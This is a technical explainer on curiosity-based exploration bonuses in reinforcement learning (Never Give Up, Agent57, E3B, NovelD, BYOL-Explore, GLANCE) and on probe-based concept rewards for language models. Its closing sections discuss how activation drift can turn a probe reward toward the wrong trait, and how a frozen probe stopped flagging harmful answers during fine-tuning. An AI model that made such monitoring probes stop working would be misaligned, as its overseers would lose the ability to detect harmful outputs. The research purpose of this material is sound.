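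episodic bonus = 1 / ( √(K₁ + K₂ + … + K_k) + 0.001 )

Each K measures the similarity to one neighbour:

K = 0.001 / (d²/m + 0.001)

Here d is the distance to that neighbour, and m is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest one. K is 1 for an identical screen and about 0.001 for a screen at a typical distance, so the sum of K over the neighbours is a soft visit count. With ten neighbours, the reward is about 9.9 for a screen at a typical distance from all of them, 0.99 for a screen with one exact match in memory, and 0.32 for a screen with ten exact matches.

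The agent then multiplies this bonus by a lifetime factor based on the error of random network distillation (RND):

factor = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation of the error

The factor stays between 1 and 5. A screen with an average error gets a factor of 1, and a screen two standard deviations above the average gets 3. Because the factor never drops below 1, a thoroughly familiar screen still earns its full episodic bonus, so this part of the reward never fades.

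A test in randomly generated mazes showed that the features matter a great deal. The walls changed colour at random at every step, and there was no task reward. With trained features, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as possible before turning back. With untrained random features, or with RND alone, agents learned only to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. They did not need to explore, since moving between two positions already produced a new picture at every step.

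Since the reward doesn't fade, a single policy would never stop pursuing it, so Never Give Up trains 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight β on the curiosity reward, from 0 to 0.3. The tests use the policy with β = 0, which learns from the task reward alone. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also recognised that a changing reward can turn the problem into one with hidden information, so they gave the network a recurrent memory and the previous step's curiosity reward as an input.

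### What each half contributes

The scores below are averages over three runs of 35 billion frames each, without sticky actions. The underlying agent, R2D2, extends DQN with a recurrent memory and runs many copies in parallel.

| Curiosity reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| Lifetime only (RND) | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| Episodic only | 3,000 | 7,700 | 40,500 |
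| Both (Never Give Up) | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |
| Average human | 4,800 | 6,500 | 69,600 |

Nearly all of the gain on Montezuma's Revenge comes from the lifetime reward, and nearly all of the gain on Pitfall! comes from the episodic reward. On Pitfall!, the full agent explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before its first task reward. The differences on Private Eye look larger than they are, because the game has only two large rewards beyond 40,000 points, each worth about 30,000.

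The comparison is imperfect because the versions with an episodic reward train 32 policies, while the lifetime-only agent uses a single curiosity weight. With a single policy, adding the lifetime factor lowered the average score on Pitfall! from 15,200 to 9,400, though the runs varied widely. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that the rooms look too much alike for RND to reward new ones, that the on-screen timer creates false novelty, and that RND agents tend to linger near danger.

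Keeping a separate task policy did not always work either. On Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the one trained only on the task reward. A score above 16,000 requires reaching the second level, and the task policy had difficulty learning the long sequence of actions that leads there.

### Agent57 and the choice of policy

Never Give Up divides its experience equally among its policies, even if some of them are useless in a particular game. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, added a way to learn which ones to use. Each of the 32 policies has its own curiosity weight and its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. At the start of an episode, each copy of the agent either picks a policy at random, which it does half the time, or picks the one with the highest

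average recent score + b/√(number of recent tries)

The constant b sets the size of the second term, and "recent" means the last 160 episodes. The score is the episode's task reward.

The second term is itself a bonus that grows back. It is b/4 for a policy the agent used in 16 of the last 160 episodes, and it rises to b/2 once that count falls to four. Ecoffet and colleagues' objection hardly applies here, because there are only 32 policies and retrying one takes a single episode. A maze has far more places to retry, and the agent may have forgotten how to reach them.

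Agent57 also estimates the task value and the curiosity value with two separate networks. Burda and colleagues had found no benefit from a second value head on a shared network, but removing the separation from Agent57 lowered its score on ten difficult games by more than 20 percentage points, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human level or better. A small test suggests why separate networks help. An agent searches a 15 × 15 room for a coin that ends the episode, so the task policy should take the shortest path to the coin, while the most curious policy should avoid it and visit everything else. With one network, the task policy got worse as the curiosity weight grew, because the network had to represent values of very different sizes.

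Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within five billion frames, and on the last one, Skiing, after 78 billion. Each reported score is the highest six-run average reached during training. The games were again run without sticky actions.

This is weaker evidence for curiosity rewards than it seems. On Skiing, the underlying agent passed the human score without a curiosity reward once its discount factor was 0.9999. When the policy-choosing method was added, still without a curiosity reward, the agent beat the benchmark on 54 games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up.

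Long training also matters. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that on the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after one billion frames and 252,900 after 90 billion. MEME, the agent introduced in that paper, scored about 83,700 after one billion frames.

### Bonuses for new directions and for crossing a frontier

E3B, the method that Creus Castanyer and colleagues combined with SOFE, replaces the memory of past screens with a matrix. If φ is the feature vector of the current observation, the bonus is

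φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

where C is the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier observations in the episode, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) describes this as a continuous version of an episodic count.

If every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and λ = 1, the bonus is exactly 1/N, where N includes the current visit. With overlapping features, the bonus depends on the direction of the state's feature vector relative to those already seen. Suppose there are two features, λ is still 1, and the agent has seen the vector (1, 0) nine times. Seeing it again earns a bonus of 0.1, while (0, 1) earns 1, and a vector of the same length halfway between the two directions earns 0.55.

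NovelD comes from Zhang and colleagues and resembles their earlier method, BeBold. It rewards a step from a familiar state s to a more novel state s′:

max( novelty(s′) − α × novelty(s), 0 )

The agent gets this bonus only the first time it enters s′ in an episode. In large environments, novelty is measured by RND's prediction error. α is usually 0.5, the value that *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) also used after preliminary tests. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) explains that the lower limit of zero avoids penalising an agent for returning to a familiar state.

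Both parts of the formula are necessary. Without the first-visit rule, an agent could step back and forth across a frontier, collecting a reward at each crossing with no penalty for returning. The rule prevents this, but it does not renew a faded reward. Novelty in the formula is measured over the agent's whole lifetime, so the reward for a particular crossing still fades as the agent becomes familiar with the far side.

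### One corridor, several bonuses

Suppose the agent starts each episode where two corridors meet. It has often walked the first 20 cells of the west corridor but has never entered the 21st. The east corridor is a dead end of 21 cells, all familiar. Lifetime novelty is 0.1 for each familiar cell, including the start, and 1 for the unvisited cell. Training began 40,000 steps ago, and the agent has spent the last 10,000 steps elsewhere, apart from returning to the start.

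An episode lasts 21 steps. The agent can walk west to the frontier, walk east to the end, or move back and forth between the start and the first cell. The table lists the total undiscounted bonus for each choice.

| Bonus | To the frontier | Into the dead end | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime novelty | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Regrowing, 0.01√τ | 22.0 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| Episodic count, 1/√N | 21.0 | 21.0 | 9.6 |
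| Episodic count × lifetime factor | 25.0 | 21.0 | 9.6 |
| E3B, one feature per cell, λ = 1 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| NovelD, α = 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| NovelD, α = 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row uses Never Give Up's method with exact counts, with the reward multiplied by 1 in familiar cells and by 5, the maximum, in the new one.

With lifetime novelty alone, moving back and forth earns as much as walking into the dead end, at least until the extra visits reduce the bonus. Under all the other bonuses, moving back and forth is a poor choice. Purely episodic bonuses do not distinguish the corridor with a frontier from the exhausted one. This does little harm if the agent can visit both corridors in one episode, but in a maze too large for that, it needs some lifetime measure to choose where to go. This may be why the episodic reward did so little by itself in Montezuma's Revenge, which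 has branching routes.

NovelD with α = 1 distinguishes a frontier from a dead end most sharply. Zhang and colleagues argue that BeBold, which works much like this version, gives about the same reward for every path to a frontier, whatever its length. If the west corridor in the table had 200 familiar cells, the NovelD reward would still be 0.9. The lifetime totals would be 21 for the frontier and 20.1 for a dead end of the same length, a difference of about 4%.

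But the agent must also be able to reach the frontier. If it has forgotten the route, a reward that comes only at the end gives it nothing to learn from along the way. Never Give Up's recipe gives a bonus of 1 for each cell on the path, while NovelD with α = 0.5 gives 0.05. An episodic bonus on every cell is therefore better for an agent that has forgotten the route, though NovelD is better for one that still remembers it.

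The benefit of combining episodic and lifetime bonuses depends on whether they are added or multiplied. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked both in an agent that multiplied E3B's episodic bonus by NovelD's lifetime bonus on four MiniHack tasks. The lifetime bonus shrank greatly during training, and the paper suggests that this is why adding the two gives little benefit over the episodic bonus alone. For example, suppose two rooms have the same episodic bonus of 1, but their lifetime bonuses are 0.02 and 0.01. The sums are almost the same, at 1.02 and 1.01, while one product is twice the other. A plain product still fades everywhere eventually, which Never Give Up prevents by keeping the lifetime multiplier at 1 or above.

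### Resetting the predictor

A designer can also renew a prediction-error reward by making the predictor forget. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *What You Think Is What You See* for an agent built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Before each action, the agent writes a prediction of what will happen next. Their training method, GLANCE, compares that prediction with the next image.

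The comparison needs a small extra network, the projector, because text and images have different internal representations. The projector turns the model's activations at the end of the written prediction into a guess at the image's features. After scaling both vectors to length 1, the curiosity reward is proportional to the squared distance between them, which equals

2 − 2 × (cosine of the angle between the vectors)

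A perfect match gives 0, and two unrelated vectors at right angles give 2.

The language model already had a rich representation of its predictions, so the projector quickly found a simple mapping that fitted the image features. The reward disappeared while the vision part of the model still had much to learn, which Li and colleagues call "curiosity drain".

To renew the reward, they track how much the prediction error changes from one training step to the next. When the change has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps, they replace the projector's weights with new random ones and keep what the vision part has learned. Each reset raises the error again, including in states the agent has visited many times. Unlike an episodic bonus, the new error doesn't depend on where the agent has recently been. Rare states give a larger reward than common ones only after the projector has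 relearned the common ones.

Li and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on five tasks: two grid puzzles, navigation in simulated rooms, control of a robot arm and drawing. The overall score averages success rates and, for the drawing task, image similarity.

| Task reward | Without GLANCE | With GLANCE | Sokoban, without | Sokoban, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, with a grade for the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
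| Sparser, without the grade | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

(The paper's text gives the 0.86 as a sparse-reward result, but its results table lists it under dense rewards.) The largest of these gains was on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the sparser reward.

These scores measure the whole method, so Li and colleagues tested the resets separately by training the agent without them on Sokoban and navigation. It learned well at first but later fell behind the agent with resets. In runs with resets, the error formed a sawtooth pattern, and the success rate rose after each spike.

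The resets probably helped, but it is less clear that they did so by renewing curiosity. The prediction error also trains the vision part of the model, so a reset renews that training signal along with the reward. Better vision could raise the success rate even if the agent explored no more than before. An experimenter could separate the two effects by using one projector to train the vision part and another only to compute the reward, then resetting only the second.

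### Can the agent use what it finds?

An episodic bonus depends on where the agent has already been in the current episode, which its current observation often doesn't show. The bonus is therefore another reward that an agent without memory often can't predict. The agent also needs memory to use what it discovered earlier in the episode.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested how much the memory matters. They trained PPO agents with five kinds of neural memory, and one agent with none, on three tasks. They trained each agent with E3B, with NovelD and with no bonus, in ten runs per combination.

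In the first task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent can learn from its mistakes if it remembers them. The table gives the success rates when the only task reward is for finishing.

| Memory | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 30% |
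| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 59% |
| None | 6% | 0% | 4% |

GRU and LSTM are older recurrent networks, and the other three are more recent designs for long sequences. The same bonus helped some of them far more than others, and E3B made the agent without memory worse. Changing the size of the bonus did not help the GRU. Over a tenfold range of weights, its success rate fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, while RetNet's rose from 30% to 47.5%.

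In the second task, the agent sees an object near the start and must later use it to choose between two directions, so guessing succeeds half the time. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet did no better than guessing. With E3B, their success rates rose by 42 to 48 percentage points, to the level of the better designs. In the third task, the agent sees a fixed sequence of ten symbols and must repeat it backwards. There is nothing to explore, and neither bonus changed any result by more than eight points.

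Malegaonkar and colleagues also varied the task reward on the path task. When they deducted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, every agent without a bonus finished with a success rate of zero, although the best policy had not changed. Exploring now lowered the agents' reward in the short run, so they stopped doing it. E3B raised the success rate to 55% for RetNet and 58% for GatedDeltaNet, close to their results without the penalty.

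A bonus could also lower performance. When the agent received a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet reached 75% without a bonus and only 61% with E3B. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between E3B's bonus, which the agent receives at every step, and a task reward that already teaches the agent what to remember. NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits and did less harm. With it, RetNet reached 78% and GatedDeltaNet rose from 67% to 82%.

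They note that neither bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed function of the state. Bonuses of this form provably leave the best policy unchanged. With γ close to 1, whatever the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher Φ, it loses on the way back. NovelD with α = 1 would come close to this form if the novelty were fixed, but its lower limit of zero removes the loss on the way back, so a round trip can give a net positive bonus.

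## What if the reward is read from features that are still being trained?

Li and colleagues deliberately renewed a faded reward by resetting part of the network that computed it, but a reward can also come back by accident. A prediction-error reward usually compares the forward model's prediction with the features of the next observation. If the network that computes those features is still training, the features of the same observation change over time, and the error changes even though the agent has seen nothing new.

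In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues give two reasons why a curiosity reward based on prediction error drifts. The forward model improves as it trains, which makes the reward fade, and this drift is part of the method. The features also change if they are still being trained, and they advise keeping that change to a minimum.

Suppose the forward model predicts the features of a familiar room exactly, as a vector of length 1, so the error is zero. Training then rotates the room's feature vector by 30° before the forward model catches up. By the formula used in GLANCE, the squared distance is now 2 − 2 cos 30° = 0.27, so the agent earns a reward for the familiar room. A change of scale affects every room at once. If the features and predictions all shrink to half their length, every squared error falls to a quarter. Burda and colleagues guard against changes of scale with batch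 normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread in the current batch.

### Stable, compact and sufficient

Burda and colleagues look for features that are stable, compact and sufficient. Stable features give the same output for the same observation throughout training. Compact features are few and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easier to predict. Sufficient features keep everything important. If they omit something, the agent may get no reward for discovering it.

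They compared four kinds:

- raw pixels
- random features, from a network with random weights that never trains
- inverse-dynamics features, the kind that Pathak and colleagues trained to identify the agent's actions
- VAE features, from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
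|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | yes | no | yes |
| Random | yes | maybe | maybe |
| Inverse-dynamics | no | yes | maybe |
| VAE | no | yes | yes |

None of the four has all three properties. Training the features first and then freezing them could make them stable, but this requires a representative set of screens, and an agent that hasn't learned to explore supplies only screens from near the start.

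In the test on 48 Atari games, agents trained without any task reward and were judged by their game scores. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. VAE features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features, and training with them was somewhat unstable. Agents with random features outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of the games, compared with 75% for agents with inverse-dynamics features. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random ones in 55% of the games.

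That is about 26 games against 22, which is close to a draw. If each game were a coin toss, the learned features would have a lead at least this large about one time in three. Burda and colleagues suggest that random features did so well partly because a fixed target is easier to predict, and partly because Atari screens are simple enough for a random network to keep most of the important information. The result doesn't show that drift is harmless, because learned and random features also differ in what they encode. Drift may have offset the benefit of better content in the learned features.

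Learned features had a clearer advantage in Super Mario Bros., where random features worked well on the training levels but inverse-dynamics features appeared to generalise better to new ones. A plausible reason is that inverse-dynamics features mainly capture what the player can do, which changes less between levels than the scenery does.

### Slowly moving targets

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, let the features improve but slow down the changes that the forward model has to follow. Their agent has two copies of the network that turns an observation into features. The online copy trains in the usual way. The target copy never trains directly. Instead, after each update, every one of its weights moves 1% of the way toward the online copy's:

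target weight ← 0.99 × target weight + 0.01 × online weight

The forward model uses what the agent has seen and the actions it takes next to predict the target copy's features for the next several observations. The prediction error trains the forward model and the online copy, and also serves as the curiosity reward.

If an online weight jumps to a new value, the target weight covers half the distance in 69 updates, so a brief fluctuation in the online weight barely changes the target. If the online weight drifts steadily, the target falls about 99 updates behind and then drifts at the same rate.

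Guo and colleagues also had to handle a reward whose size keeps changing. They divide it by a running standard deviation, as RND does, then subtract a running average and set any negative result to zero. With normalised errors of 0.5, 1 and 3 and an average of 1.5, only the third error produces a reward, of 1.5. As that error shrinks, the average falls and the other errors begin to produce rewards. Without the subtraction, the agent still reached about human level on Atari, but its median human-normalised score on the ten hardest exploration games was little more than half as high.

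The most relevant test raised the target's decay rate from 0.99 to 1, which freezes the target at its random starting weights. On the ten Atari games, the frozen version scored much worse than the full agent. It was the only one of four altered versions that did not beat every competing method, including RND. DM-HARD-8 is a set of eight 3D tasks in which the agent must use objects in the right order to reach an apple. The full agent did well on five of these tasks and beat humans on four, while the frozen version did poorly on most of them.

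The frozen version and RND both reached the maximum score on one task, Navigate Cubes. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features leads an agent to explore by moving through space, which is enough for that task, while the other tasks require handling objects and using tools.

Frozen features did much worse here than in Burda and colleagues' study, where they did about as well as learned features. Part of the difference may come from the choice of games, since Guo and colleagues tested only the hardest. The policy also shares the online network's features, so in the frozen version, training that network to predict random targets gave the policy worse features to act on. Testing an agent with frozen targets and a separate policy network would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the reward.

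### Curiosity about a language model's own activations

A large language model already contains ready-made features, because each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Reinforcement learning can train such a model by sampling several answers to a prompt and making the ones a checker accepts more likely. The model tends to settle on a few kinds of answer, so researchers have started to add curiosity rewards.

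*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of bonus as E3B to a language model's activations. Each answer's vector is the average of its last-layer activations. The matrix in the formula covers a group of answers to the same prompt, including the one being scored, instead of the earlier observations in an episode. With λ = 1 again, if three answers in a group of four have the vector (1, 0) and the fourth has (0, 1), the first three earn 0.25 each and the fourth earns 0.5.

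This bonus avoids much of the drift problem because it compares only answers from the same group. If the same version of the model computes all their vectors, it doesn't matter what the vectors were earlier in training. If training had turned every vector by 60°, the bonuses would still be 0.25 and 0.5, because the formula depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. (Tuyls and colleagues first compress each vector to 512 numbers with a random projection, so this holds only approximately for their version.) The method also needs no predictor network. Like an episodic bonus, it starts afresh with each group, and it doesn't run out as long as the answers differ.

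The bonus was added to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer relative to the others in its group. On AIME 2024 contest problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus was as likely to produce at least one correct answer in 80 tries as a model trained with plain GRPO was in 256 tries.

Some ways of measuring novelty in activations don't work. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried counting visits by sorting each answer's embedding (a vector that represents the whole text) into a cell, as count-based agents do with game screens. Most answers landed in the same few cells or in neighboring ones, so the counts barely distinguished them. Tuyls and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their formula measures continuous differences among answers to one prompt, which sorting the answers into cells would hide.

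Dai and colleagues instead use a bonus that needs no features, the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The bonus fades as the model becomes more confident of an answer, from 0.69 if every token had a probability of 50% to 0.11 at 90%. They also cap it at a fraction of the task reward and lower its weight during training. For models trained with PPO, they use a different bonus, the disagreement among several value estimates. They report a gain of about three points on AIME problems.

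### A predictor inside the policy

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, come closest to the original recipe of a forward model on learned features. Their model trains on the one problem it is trying to solve, such as packing circles into a square, by writing programs that an evaluator scores. A small network φ encodes the activation s before a token and the activation s′ after it, and a predictor f guesses the second from the first and the token:

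error = ½ || φ(s′) − f(φ(s), token) ||

The error becomes a bonus only where the model chose a token other than its own favourite.

The predictor, the encoder φ and the model whose activations they read all change during a run. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a large error can therefore reflect drift or a weak predictor instead of a new idea. They also point out that the encoder and predictor train together on this error alone. The error would be zero if the encoder gave the same output for every input, and nothing in the method prevents this collapse.

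The bonus fades because a schedule lowers its weight over the run to a fixed minimum. Before applying the weight, the method subtracts each training round's average error and divides by the standard deviation, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 produce practically the same bonuses as errors of 0.01 and 0.02. If the encoder did begin to collapse, this rescaling would magnify the small differences that remained.

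CURIO was tested on six mathematical problems with models of 8 to 235 billion parameters. Averaged over three runs, it beat the same training without curiosity on five problems and tied on circle packing. The largest gain was on a matrix problem, from 0.785 to 0.928 with the largest model. Some gains were tiny, such as 0.01% on a problem of Paul Erdős. Feng and colleagues note that differences between averages do not establish statistical significance.

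They also compared the moving features with two frozen substitutes, the activations of the model before training and those of a different language model. The moving features did best on most of the six tasks, though a frozen version did best on some. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' result, but it is a mild test of drift. Each run makes only 50 updates, all to a small set of added weights (an adapter), so the activations may not have moved far.

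### Rewards for a concept

A designer can also reward a model for showing a concept more often. To do this, the designer trains a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from the model's activations. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, which measures how far the activation points along one direction.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce false claims by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Two probes mark claims in its answers that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and another two probes score its retractions and corrections. The researchers trained the probes on labels from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. The reward multiplies the probe's score by scores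 for legibility and for staying on topic.

The trained model, running with the probes and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

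During training, Prasad and colleagues computed the reward by running probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained, so the features behind the reward could not drift. After 360 training steps, they ran the same probes on the trained model's own activations to choose among its attempts, and the share of successful corrections and retractions hardly changed. This is reassuring, but it comes from a single run, and training had given the model no direct reason to change the activations the probes would read.

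### What happens when the direction turns

Suppose a linear probe points exactly along a concept's direction and reads 1.00 on a typical example of the concept. If training rotates the concept's direction away from the probe by some angle, the reading falls to the cosine of that angle. The probe initially reads 0 on a second, unrelated feature at right angles to it, but if the activations rotate as a whole, that feature can move toward the probe as the concept moves away.

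| Turn | Reading for the concept | Reading for the unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The unrelated feature's reading would be negative if the activations turned the other way, and it would stay at 0 if only the concept's direction moved.

The weaker reading is the smaller problem, at least for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 therefore have the same effect as 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO also has no value network, so it avoids the stale value estimates that cause problems for other agents when a reward changes.

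The unrelated feature is more serious because it can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the concept is admitting a mistake and the unrelated feature is formal wording. Answer A admits its mistake in plain words, with strength 1 on the concept and 0 on formality. Answer B is very formal but barely admits anything, with strengths 0.2 and 1. The original probe scores A at 1 and B at 0.2. After the probe turns 60° toward formality, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.1 + 0.87 = 0.97. Beyond about 39°, B scores higher than A, so training rewards the formal answer more than the one that admits its mistake.

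### How far directions turn in practice

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured such a turn by comparing a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school maths problems. In each model, he found the direction that separates prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recalling a fact. Across the 28 layers, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63°. The direction hardly changed in the earliest layers and turned most in the middle layers, by about 80°.

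A new probe on the GRPO-trained model still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so the information had survived in a different direction. Nabi tested each direction only on its own version of the model, so we don't know how well the old probe would have worked on the new one. The 63° turn doesn't settle this, because two standard ways of finding the direction in the middle layers of the original model gave directions as much as 43° apart, and both separated the prompts almost perfectly. The two kinds of prompt are also easy to distinguish, since a classifier that saw only their words was right 96% of the time.

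*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested old probes on a changed model. In all six comparisons, the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Dingeto then ran the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs and, without using labels, fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) between their activations. The map restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so real drift also involves stretching and skewing, which the table above leaves out.

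Dingeto's models were still learning to predict text in general, which probably changes a network more than a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that, in later training, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, shifted several alignment-related concept directions and moved the examples with and without each concept closer together. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards largely preserved them. This seems to conflict with Nabi's result, but the distance between two groups of activations can stay the same while the direction from one to the other changes. The two studies also used different models and concepts.

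### What it costs to keep the reading accurate

| Remedy | Extra memory | Extra work during training | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the original model | a second model | run each answer through the copy | none |
| Refitting the probe | almost none | train the probe again at intervals | yes, each time |
| Affine map to the old activations | stored activations for a fixed set of texts | run the current model on those texts at intervals | none |
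| Slow target copy | a second model | run each answer through the copy and average the weights | yes, because the probe must follow the copy |

The simplest remedy is to read the reward from a frozen copy of the model. For a model of 12 billion parameters at two bytes each, the copy takes 24 gigabytes. If training changes only an adapter, as in CURIO, almost no extra memory is needed, because switching the adapter off restores the original model. Each answer still requires an extra run through the model. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

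By these figures, refitting with fresh Gemini labels for 1% of the answers would cost about $3,400, nearly doubling the cost of the reward. Refitting is much cheaper when labels are easy to get, for example when a program can check the concept.

The affine map keeps the existing labels usable. Storing 10,000 activations takes about 20 megabytes for a model with 1,024 numbers per activation. But the map can only translate what the old model already represented, and the fixed texts may become unlike those the model now writes.

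A slow target copy suits curiosity better than it suits a fixed probe. Suppose a concept's direction turns 60° steadily over 1,500 updates. By the end, a copy that lags 99 updates behind has turned about 56°, so the probe gives 0.56 instead of 0.50. Keeping a second model therefore gains the designer almost nothing unless the probe is also refitted to the copy.

Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, changes the model instead of the probe. Small linear predictors train along with the model and reward it for keeping chosen content readable, so they can't fall behind. In tests on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the chosen content was a set of 64 words. Newly trained probes could read that content reliably, and the ordinary prediction loss rose by about 0.01, too little to distinguish from zero in three runs. The tests did not include reinforcement learning against a reward read from the same activations,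 and RECAP requires the designer to decide in advance which concepts matter.

### Where the parallel breaks

A curiosity reward should fade, but a concept reward, such as one for correcting false claims, should not. If that reward shrank as corrections became common, the model would lose its incentive to make them, much as Burda and colleagues' RND agents stopped collecting objects that were no longer novel. Drift that brings back a faded curiosity reward can be useful, as the deliberate resets in GLANCE were, but any change in a concept reward's score for the same text is an error.

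Freezing the features also has different drawbacks for the two kinds of reward. An agent that starts with a random network has no useful features to freeze, and its early features may not capture what it discovers later. A pretrained language model can represent the concept before reward training starts, so a probe on a frozen copy may lose little accuracy. The frozen copy works less well if training leads the model to write text unlike anything the original was trained on.

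When its features change, a curiosity reward still measures what is hard for the predictor, but a concept reward can start to reward something other than the concept. The average reward may keep rising while this happens, as it would for the formal answers in the example, so a designer has to check a sample of answers by a method that doesn't use the probe. Training may also change the activations in ways that make a probe stop working. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful answers during fine-tuning, while the directions of refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° to follow the change.

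Activations have been measured to drift enough to ruin some old probes, but it is still a conjecture that ordinary drift would spoil a concept reward during reinforcement learning, because Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from the frozen copy throughout. They could test this by training a second model with the same probes reading its own current activations, and having Gemini grade both models' answers. A third model, with probes refitted every 50 steps, would show whether following the drift works better than avoiding it.
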